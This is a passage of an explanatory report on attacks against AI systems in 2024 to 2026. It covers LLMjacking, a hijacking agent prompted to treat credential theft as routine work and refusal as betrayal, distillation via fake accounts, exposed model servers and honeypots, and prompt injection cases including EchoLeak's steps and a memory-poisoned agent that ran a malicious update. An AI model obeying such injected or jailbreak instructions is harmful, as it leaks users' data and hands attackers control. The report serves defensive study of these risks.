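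TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. Other accounts of Google's report don't include this claim, and even at $125,000 an hour, six minutes would cost $12,500.

Jet Night can make a profit only because it doesn't pay for the model time it sells. Suppose 1,000 customers pay it a total of $60,000 a month and use $1 million worth of model time. A reseller that bought the access legitimately would lose $940,000 a month. Jet Night keeps the $60,000, minus what it pays for stolen keys and servers, and the victims lose nearly $17 for every dollar it takes in. It can also cut its price almost as far as it likes and still make a profit.

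The low price alone does not prove theft. Duggan puts the legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250 a month, and an AI company may also lose money on its heaviest subscribers. The stolen keys and the outages that Jet Night announced to its customers are much better evidence. Google thinks the outages happened when victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

Unit 42 also describes thefts in which criminals connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Google's report may include some of the same incidents, so the two reports' figures shouldn't be added together. Duggan mentions a slower theft, in which a stolen key belonging to a non-profit that evaluates AI was used to run up about $600,000 in model charges over three weeks, or a little under $29,000 a day.

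Losses seem to have grown since 2024, although the headline figures are similar. Sysdig first estimated that a theft could cost more than $46,000 a day and soon raised the estimate to over $100,000, the same figure Google reported two years later. But Sysdig's figure was for what a thief could spend with an expensive model, while Google's was for actual spending. CrowdStrike's data suggest that the practice is fairly common. Business Standard reports that running up a victim's costs was the most frequent technique in MITRE ATLAS's Impact category, which made up 8% of all the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed in a year.

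### Hijacked models that plan break-ins

Some thieves keep the stolen access and use it to attack other people. The clearest example is the hijacking agent that Symantec described in October 2026, after its decoy had captured the agent's instructions. Much of the captured text was meant to stop the model from refusing. Markovic reports that one part described reading password files and API keys as ordinary development work. Another part told the model to play a companion who was devoted to the operator and would see any refusal as betrayal. The request also came with about 74 tools, including ones for copying exposed databases and controlling a botnet.

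When someone else pays for the model, a plan like this is affordable and even a small income is profit. A full run of 100,000 steps needs at least 100,000 calls to the model, which would cost at least $30,000 at 30 cents a call, the rate in Sysdig's 2024 burst. The operators hoped to earn money by mining cryptocurrency, but the mining script seems to have been written for camera servers, which are unlikely to earn that much.

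Amazon has described a scheme that funds itself even more directly. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, its decoys received requests from agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing. The requests contained the agents' notes on their campaigns. In the largest campaign, Heaton reports, the agents stole AI keys, which then covered the cost of searching for more. The agents graded each key by what it gave access to and gave a low value to any key that had been public for over 30 days, presumably because other thieves would already have found it.

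Securing a company's AI keys may therefore also protect others outside the company. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues this in Sugue's report, where he warns of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

### Copying a model through its answers

A reseller's customers may also want to train their own models on a leading model's answers. Unit 42 warns that states could do this through transfer stations, at a fraction of the usual cost of training. Unit 42 doesn't describe an actual case, but American AI companies have made similar accusations against Chinese competitors.

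The method is called distillation. A developer sends a strong model a large number of prompts in an area such as programming, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Answers that show the reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer never gets the strong model's internal numbers and copies only the abilities that the prompts draw out. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the main American providers forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China at all.

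A company that wants to do this anyway needs many accounts, because providers limit each account's use and close suspicious ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account. MSSP Alert puts one person's normal use at 500 to 1,000 calls a day, so each account could have looked ordinary.

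DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, though a small number of well-chosen answers can be valuable. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller versions of R1 that it released in 2025.

The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get its Gemini model to reveal its full reasoning. The three companies' claims rest mostly on their own account records, which outsiders can't check, and all three compete with the companies they accuse. Better evidence would be hard to get, because only they can see this traffic.

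In September 2025, when the journal Nature published its paper on R1, DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI. It said the model underlying R1 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company had not included such answers deliberately. This could explain some similarities between the models, but it doesn't address fraudulent accounts. Critics of the American companies add that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral complaint, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake.

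Distillation with stolen keys is LLMjacking and should almost certainly count as hacking. Distillation through fraudulent accounts is harder to classify. It is closer to fraud and breach of contract than to a break-in, because nobody steals a password, the model answers as it was designed to, and the provider may be paid for every token. But the false identities are meant to defeat a control on who may use the service, and the provider can lose something that cost a great deal to build. MITRE ATLAS classifies copying a model through its answers as an attack technique, regardless of who pays for the queries. It is reasonable to call these campaigns attacks on AI but to count them separately from break-ins, and by campaign rather than by exchange, because Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would otherwise be far larger than every other figure.

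## 2024 to 2026: Unprotected model servers and flaws in AI software

Attackers don't need a stolen key to use a server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet. The first known campaign against such servers targeted Ray, free software that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it. People send Ray jobs through a control page, and a job can be any program. The page has no password check, so anyone who can reach it can run their own commands on someone else's machines over a network, which is called remote code execution.

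Researchers reported this flaw and four others in late 2023. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022, because Ray is meant to run whatever people submit and its documentation says to keep it on a closed network. That describes the design fairly, but many scanning tools skip disputed CVEs, so a company checking its systems for known flaws could easily miss this one. Oligo Security, which named the attacks ShadowRay in March 2024, also found that Ray's official guide for one common type of installation encouraged people to open the control page to every network.

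Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, with signs of intrusion going back to 5 September 2023. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. Most of the clusters had cryptocurrency-mining software or a hidden connection that let the attacker return. The clusters also held database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Job histories show that attackers copied password files, but for most of the other secrets, Oligo shows only that an intruder could have taken them.

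Oligo estimated that the affected machines were worth almost a billion dollars. That would rent about 1,165 top machines for a year at the yearly price of $858,480 each that Oligo quotes. The estimate is for the value of the hardware, not what the attackers earned, which was probably far less.

Attackers were still exploiting the flaw in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group that used Ray's own scheduling to start a cryptocurrency miner on every machine in a cluster. The miner took only about 60% of the processing power to avoid notice, and it shut down rival miners. The style of the code suggests that an LLM wrote some of it, which would make this an AI-enabled attack on AI. The paper also reports that the number of exposed Ray servers, some of them honeypots, had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000. Elsewhere it calls the increase tenfold,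 which would mean it started from about 20,000, so the size of the increase is unclear.

### Why the servers are open

Companies run their own models to save money, keep their data private and have more control, according to Elzer and colleagues. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and Ollama is one of the most popular programs for running them. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, explains that changing one setting opens Ollama to other machines. A developer might do this to use the model from a laptop, but if no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can use it too.

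Ollama has no login of its own, though requests for one date back to October 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). In 2024 a volunteer wrote working code for a login, but Ollama's founder turned it down, saying that organisations handle logins in many different ways. He suggested putting a separate program, a proxy, in front of Ollama to check passwords. LeakIX's scans found 12,269 servers whose owners hadn't done this, many of them on rented cloud machines. LeakIX calls the founder's decision negligent and compares it with the early history of MongoDB, a database program that also came without a password. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and the developers eventually changed the default settings.

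Ollama is one of many such programs. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services across 15 of them. The published version, *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), reports that strangers could often perform critical operations without logging in.

### What a stranger can do

A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can list its models and use them. The owner pays for the electricity or, if the server passes requests to a paid cloud model, for the tokens. The stranger may also be able to delete a model or copy one that the owner spent months adapting. If the model can search company documents, the stranger may be able to steal their contents just by asking for a summary.

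SentinelLABS considers tools the most serious risk, and 48% of the servers it observed advertised support for them. That figure probably overstates the danger, because it counts servers whose models can request a tool even if the owner has not connected any.

Flaws in the software let a stranger do more. In path traversal, an attacker enters a file path where a program expects a plain name, which makes the program read or write files outside its folder. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server connect to an address the attacker chooses, such as that of an internal system that outsiders can't reach.

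Path traversal can lead to remote code execution, as it did with a 2024 flaw in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032. The attacker gets the server to download a model from a site they control. The download puts a file in the wrong place, and the server later runs it. About 1,000 of the servers LeakIX found in 2026 still had this flaw. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a newer flaw, in which a malformed model file makes Ollama read neighbouring memory that may contain secrets. Requiring a login would keep most strangers from reaching either flaw, though it wouldn't remove them.

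### How many servers are open

The published figures for Ollama differ mainly because some are snapshots and others are cumulative totals over most of a year.

| Source | Type of count | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, September 2025 | Snapshot, one day | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Snapshot | 12,269 |
| Shodan search cited by Elzer and colleagues, 2026 | Snapshot | Nearly 20,000 |
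| Xu and others, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Cumulative, 362 days | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | Cumulative, 293 days | 175,108 |

SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once. A core of about 23,000 servers, a number much closer to the snapshot counts, produced 76% of its observations. ThaiCERT cites a figure of more than 300,000 from the security company Cyera. That is about 15 times the Shodan figure, so it is unlikely to be a clean snapshot.

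Even the snapshot counts may be too high. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) explains that many of the apparent Ollama servers on Amazon's network were running dozens of unrelated services at once, as a honeypot would. Removing the suspicious machines halved the total. Censys then asked the remaining 10,600 servers two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow, but the number of models a stranger could have used that day was probably much closer to 1,500 than to 175,000.

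### Four decoys in the summer of 2026

Elzer and colleagues built a honeypot named Ollure to find out what strangers do with an open server. It imitates Ollama but has no model behind it, so an intruder can't use it to harm anyone. It copies Ollama's delays to seem real. Answering a question takes two or three seconds, and downloading a medium-sized model takes more than eight minutes.

The more flexible of Ollure's two versions remembers a visitor's earlier requests, repeats words when asked and does basic arithmetic, because the team had noticed that visitors often use such tasks as tests. The team put a copy of each version on rented cloud machines in Frankfurt and another copy of each on the university's network. All four ran from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They received 290,887 requests, most of them only for information about the server or its models.

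| What the visitor wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79% |
| An answer from a model | 56,063 | 19% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The total averages about 866 requests per decoy per day, or 676 without the one address that sent 22% of all requests. The busiest decoy received about 1,859 requests a day and the quietest 244. Across all four, an average of only 33 new addresses appeared each day.

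Most of the visitors who wanted an answer didn't seem interested in its content. More than half of the prompts were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, and others asked the model to reverse a string of letters or remember the word "banana". These are easy ways to check that a real model is answering. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

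Attempts to download models were even more concentrated. Only 45 addresses made all 3,832 attempts, and 94% went to one decoy. In 58% of the attempts, the requested model name looked like a test, and often no such model exists. Another 501 attempts were for "abliterated" models, which are altered so they no longer refuse requests. The visitors who asked for these models sent very few harmful prompts, though a person might want one on a stranger's server to produce material that commercial services block.

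About 150 requests, or one in 2,000, were clear attempts to exploit the server, though this total may count some requests twice. In 55 download requests, the model's name was a path to a file such as a cloud password or a private login key. Ten requests were SSRF attempts against internal addresses, and 31 contained outside addresses, most of which would have let the sender see whether the server had connected. There were 29 attempts to create a model under the name of a well-known one, and 27 attempts to insert a message asking the owner for a Bitcoin donation. The total leaves out cryptocurrency mining scripts, which visitors hid in the settings of new models, and attempts to exhaust the server with endless answers.

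Some of the other requests are harder to explain. Five were attempts to create a character called Drakonchik, an AI "with a soul" that would recruit students to a research group. Another 172 were instructions to pretend to be a more capable model. A reseller could use these to charge for a good model while supplying a cheap one, although the study doesn't establish who sent them.

Elzer and colleagues matched the attempts they saw to 14 of the 16 tactics in MITRE ATLAS and nine of the ten OWASP risks. The attempts were varied but not necessarily common, because a handful of requests is enough to cover a category.

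Ordinary requests are weak evidence of bad intent, since research scanners make them too. A request for a private key is much stronger evidence, but a security researcher might also make one to test for the flaw.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions

In January 2026, Hackread reported on a similar experiment under the headline *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*. The fake servers belonged to GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, not to the hackers. These honeypots had recorded 91,403 sessions since October 2025.

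Two addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They sent harmless messages, most often just "hi", to more than 73 model endpoints. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for badly configured proxies that would give them free use of commercial models. It attributes the activity to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting other software. That history is good evidence of a criminal purpose, and a list of such proxies would be valuable to anyone who resells hijacked access. But these sessions were one operation's search for targets, not break-ins.

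The other campaign that GreyNoise describes used SSRF and came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. It peaked at Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise judged that the people behind it were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", who look for flaws in return for rewards, partly because they used a free service that notifies the sender when an SSRF attempt succeeds. Most of the outside addresses in the Ollure study belonged to the same service. However, Oligo saw criminals use it on Ray clusters in 2024, so its use doesn't reliably distinguish researchers from attackers.

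HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five AI services, ran at one site for 20 days. According to Elzer and colleagues, it received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses.

| Honeypot | Length | Total | Addresses | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | About four months | 91,403 sessions | 62 in one campaign, two in the other | About 750 sessions |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 | 834 requests |
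| Ollure | 84 days | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | 3,463 requests, or 866 per decoy |

The close match between HIVE-AI's daily figure and Ollure's figure per decoy is probably a coincidence, because HIVE-AI offered five services at one site, while each Ollure decoy offered one. Ollure also averaged 104 requests per address, compared with 14 for HIVE-AI, so its total depends much more on a few persistent visitors. GreyNoise counted sessions rather than requests. The three totals also can't show a trend, because the teams used different decoys in different places.

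The experiments do support the claim that scanners find open servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a researcher who put a fake model server online using a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and 500 prepared answers. Shodan listed it within three hours, and an hour later strangers began testing what it could do.

Some strangers use the exposed systems they find. *Proof Over Prediction*, from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, reports that several groups ran their own AI work through its exposed decoys. Another attacker accidentally sent a session with OpenAI's coding agent Codex through one of the decoys. The session revealed a scanner built to find servers running LiteLLM, a program that can hold the keys to many paid AI accounts.

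### Counting flaws in AI software

The longest series of figures on flaws in AI software comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVEs for AI-related keywords, had an LLM check the matches, and found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025.

| Year | CVEs in AI systems | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|
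| 2018 | 178 | 0.95% |
| 2020 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2023 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

The jump in 2021 came mostly from Google's audit of TensorFlow, its software for building models. About half of the 6,086 CVEs concern graphics processors and related hardware and drivers, and many of those flaws would probably exist without the AI boom. The figures for newer software are more informative. CVEs in LLM tools and applications rose from 419 in 2024 to 756 in 2025, and CVEs in MCP servers rose from none to 95. Girnus and colleagues take the shift towards applications as a sign that attackers are following companies' use of AI, but researchers, rather than attackers, often find these flaws.

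Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* reports 935 flaws in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies only about 94 in the earlier quarter, while Trend Micro's total for 2025 averages more than 530 a quarter. Kaspersky must be using a much narrower definition or different data. At 935 a quarter, a full year would bring about 3,700 flaws, just above Trend Micro's forecast of 2,800 to 3,600 for 2026. Trend Micro's forecast is a rise of only 31% to 69% because it starts from a much higher count for 2025.

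Critical flaws increased more slowly than the total. *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Kaspersky counted 119 of them, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025, but their share of all flaws fell from about a quarter to 13%. One likely reason is that more people are looking for flaws, often with AI's help, and are reporting less serious ones too. Kaspersky's full report, Securelist's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, attributes the record number of new CVEs mainly to the use of AI to write software and find flaws in it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes the same surge in software of all kinds.

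Counts of AI-related CVEs also depend on the choice of keywords. When Talos (2026), Cisco's security research group, added "openclaw" to its keyword list, its count rose by 536. The group's analyst is considering whether to stop publishing the figure.

### LiteLLM and the value of a gateway

A company that uses models from several providers often connects its programs to them through a gateway. LiteLLM is a popular free one. The gateway stores the company's real API keys and gives each team a substitute key with its own spending limit. This is safer than copying the real keys into dozens of programs, but it puts all the real keys in one database.

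In April 2026 LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the code that checks those substitute keys. The code pasted whatever key a caller presented directly into a database query, so a caller could present database commands instead and the database would carry them out. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The attacker didn't need an account, because the query ran before LiteLLM had decided whether to let the caller in. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, say in *Security Update* that someone reported the flaw through the company's reward programme and that a fixed version was available before the announcement.

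Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database, which many companies' security tools check. The developers had posted the warning on their own page nearly four days earlier, so an attacker watching that page could have known about the flaw for more than five days before the first recorded attempt. The 36-hour figure is more relevant to a company that relies on automatic alerts.

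The attacker went straight to the three tables that held the substitute keys, the providers' keys and the gateway's settings, and skipped the tables of users and teams. When one table name didn't work, the attacker tried it again with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark concludes that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from an LLM.

An open Ollama server usually lets a thief use one machine. According to Clark, a single record in a LiteLLM database often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a login for Amazon's AI service. A thief could use or resell each separately. The substitute keys are valuable too, because LiteLLM accepts them from any address by default. Criminals have also tried to get such keys by tampering with LiteLLM's software packages.

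Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, so this was an attempted theft with no confirmed loss. Dholakia and Jaffer say the effect depends on how a company set up its gateway, and they recommend checking the database's records for suspicious queries. Clark advises companies to replace every key on any affected gateway that was open to the internet, even without proof of theft. Clark's advice is probably better for most companies, because replacing keys takes some staff time, while one missed key can lead to a very large bill.

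## 2025 to 2026: Hidden instructions that turn AI assistants against their users

The LiteLLM flaw of April 2026 allowed SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. The standard protection is a parameterised query, which sends the database the command and the caller's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

A database can enforce a separation between data and instructions, which prevents SQL injection, but nobody has an equivalent defence against prompt injection. An LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and only predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains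 hidden text telling the model to approve it, the model may well do so. A developer can label the CV as data and train the model to respect such labels. The model usually does, but this isn't guaranteed because the label is only more text in the prompt.

David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers. Programmers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer defaults. He worries that companies are now adding LLMs to most of their software just as carelessly.

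The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed that a user could make a model abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read and never talks to the model directly. This form became much more dangerous once companies connected assistants to their mailboxes and files, because the attacker doesn't need an account and the user doesn't have to make a mistake.

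### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams messages. In January 2025 Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could get confidential data out of Copilot by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the five stages of the attack (CVE-2025-32711).

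1. The email arrives. It reads like an ordinary business request to the person receiving it, so it gets past Microsoft's classifier, a program that looks for prompt injection.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the outsider's email into the prompt alongside internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the documents and writes them into the address of an outside web link. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
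4. The link points to an image, and the chat window fetches images automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything.
5. The window accepts images only from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams service is on the approved list, however, and will fetch any address it receives. It requests the attacker's address, with the company's data inside it, and the data appears in the log of the attacker's server.

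The email also kept Copilot from mentioning it in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. This was a zero-click attack, but someone still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

A working defence at any one stage would have stopped the theft or made it depend on a user's click. The last three stages relied on gaps in filters and web settings, which Microsoft could close without solving prompt injection. Microsoft installed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

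No customer seems to have been harmed. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used the flaw before the fix, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* relays Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in daily use, not that a criminal used it.

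### Three conditions for stealing data

Five days after Aim Labs published, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker might have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak private data to an attacker. All three are common in the products that companies most want to use.

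| | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | The mailbox and company files | Email from anyone | Replies, or links and images in its answers |
| Browser agent | Every account the user is logged in to | Every page it opens | Visiting an address or filling in a form |
| Coding agent | Source code, passwords and API keys | Online guides and other people's code | The command line or a built-in browser |

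Copilot could send data to a stranger just by loading an image, but a security review might have missed this because Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. This is also the easiest condition to remove from an email assistant, because most people can do without outside images in its answers.

A browser agent is much harder to protect because its job is to open unfamiliar web pages. Its owner could keep it logged out of all accounts, but then it couldn't book a flight or check an order. Check Point Research describes a test in which a single malicious calendar invitation got Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to reveal a user's saved passwords. In a second test, an AI browser went through an entire phishing scam in under four minutes without human involvement.

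Coding agents are vulnerable in much the same way. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type in an online guide to connecting two pieces of software. The agent read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and used its browser to send them to a malicious site. A company can reduce this risk by running the agent on a machine that holds no keys and can reach only a few websites, but the agent then can't do some of its work.

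Willison's rule addresses data theft, so it misses some other harms. The imaginary shop's assistant could pay a fraudulent refund because of text in a complaint, even if it had no private data to leak. David C passes on a rule that also covers this case, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its powers should drop to those the company would give that person. The shop would never let a stranger approve refunds, so its assistant should lose that power when it reads a stranger's complaint.

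An attack can span several conversations. Check Point tested an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, and that kept long-term notes and took part in Discord chats. An ordinary Discord user gradually filled its notes with false information until the agent put that user's requests above its own rules. The agent then ran a fake system update that gave the attacker control of the computer. It had refused the same command before its notes were changed. Removing an agent's powers while it reads a stranger's message is therefore not enough if it saves what it read and later gets those powers back.

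### What criminals have done so far

EchoLeak and the browser and coding cases were demonstrations by researchers. The largest figure for criminal use comes from CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report. According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*, criminals injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

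This is good evidence that criminals try to turn companies' own AI tools against them. But ITPro doesn't explain how the prompts reached the tools or whether the thefts succeeded. The route matters because an intruder who already has malware on a programmer's computer, perhaps from a malicious software package, can give orders directly to the AI tool installed there. If the prompts arrived that way, better handling of strangers' emails would not have helped any of the 90 organisations.

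CrowdStrike also found a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI mail-sorting system and help the email get through. CrowdStrike's researchers warn that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale".

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes the clearest example of a criminal purpose, a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker. Unit 42 also found a page promoting an imitation of a betting site, one that told agents to delete their database, and one that tried to make an agent buy a subscription. It grades such pages by what their creators wanted, because it can rarely tell whether an injection worked. A single line written as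 a joke can therefore get its highest grade, "critical".

### Injections on the open web

The most thorough survey suggests that jokes and quarrels with AI companies are far more common than attempted theft. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had saved in October 2025. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Shodan and Censys brought the total to 15,387. More than three-quarters were in material published by the website's own operator. In the table, an injection with several aims counts more than once.

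| Aim of the injection | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

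The first row includes 157 destructive commands, such as orders to delete a database. Adding the 13 attempts to steal data gives at most 170 injections, or 1.1% of the total, that were aimed at theft or destruction. Many of the injections are also fairly old. Of the pages the researchers found in an archive from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise 100 pages, each in four formats, and checking all 5,200 answers by hand. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 cases, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. Plain text was the riskiest format, at 3.9%, probably because removing a page's formatting also removes the signs that someone had hidden the text. In six cases, a model flagged the injection but still followed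 it.

These rates are little guide to how a current agent would cope with a skilled attacker, because most of the injections were crude and the models had no tools or private data. Some of the rates were also low partly because trials failed. When the researchers supplied a page's full code, between a fifth and a quarter of the trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

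Google reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after searching Common Crawl. The injections it found were mostly pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few meant to steal data were unsophisticated, and Google saw no sign of attackers using, on a large scale, the better methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of injections Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google gives no totals, and the archive's monthly snapshots vary between two and three billion pages, so part of the increase could come from a larger snapshot.

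Both surveys could easily miss the worst attacks because they searched for known phrases, mostly on public pages. An attacker can show a malicious page only to AI agents, and an email like the one in EchoLeak would not appear in a web archive.

Check Point's detections come from prompts that its products inspect, so they can include private material. Detections of long malicious prompts rose fivefold in spring 2026, while detections of short ones stayed about the same. Check Point takes this as a sign of more indirect prompt injection. It also notes that long prompts of every kind have become more common because agents now feed models much more outside text, which could account for part of the increase. A detection does not mean that an attack succeeded. The roughly 15,300 injections mentioned in Check Point's report come from the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, which the report cites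 as further support, so they are not additional cases.

Ordinary businesses have been doing something similar to the attack on the OpenClaw agent's notes. According to Check Point, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, in which a "Summarize with AI" link contained hidden instructions. One click added a note to the user's AI assistant telling it to treat the company as a trusted source. This is deceptive marketing rather than a break-in, but it gives the assistant a lasting bias toward the company.

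None of these organisations describes a confirmed case of a criminal stealing a company's data in the way EchoLeak made possible. Such thefts may have happened without the victims noticing. Still, criminals already know how to get the same data with a stolen password.

### Training and filters

Developers train their models to give a user's instructions priority over anything in a document, which helps a lot but leaves a substantial risk. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of varying ability on simulated tasks in which several agents worked together. With only the models' own resistance to protect the agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. This is far above the 0.6% that Khodayari and colleagues found for commercial models, mainly because these attacks came from a benchmark designed to test agents that use tools rather than from random websites.

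An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 12.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.6% per attempt, a hundred attempts would have a 45% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that ignores one email will probably ignore an identical copy. But an attacker can change the wording each time.

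Filters are separate programs that check text before it reaches the model and block anything that looks like an injection. They are easy to add to an existing product and catch many crude attacks. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways, and advises companies to be wary of any product marketed as a way to "stop" prompt injection. More advanced filters can fail too, as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email did.

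Published tests often make filters look better than they are, because most use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker who fails will try something else. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt. A second model revised each attack repeatedly, and its only feedback was whether the previous version had worked. One filter, PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a current agent might do better behind the same filter, but the filter's perfect score depended on the attacks being fixed.

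Attackers with more resources do even better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using much more computing power and, in some tests, human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Few criminals would put that much effort into attacking an ordinary company, so the AutoDojo results are probably a better guide to everyday risk.

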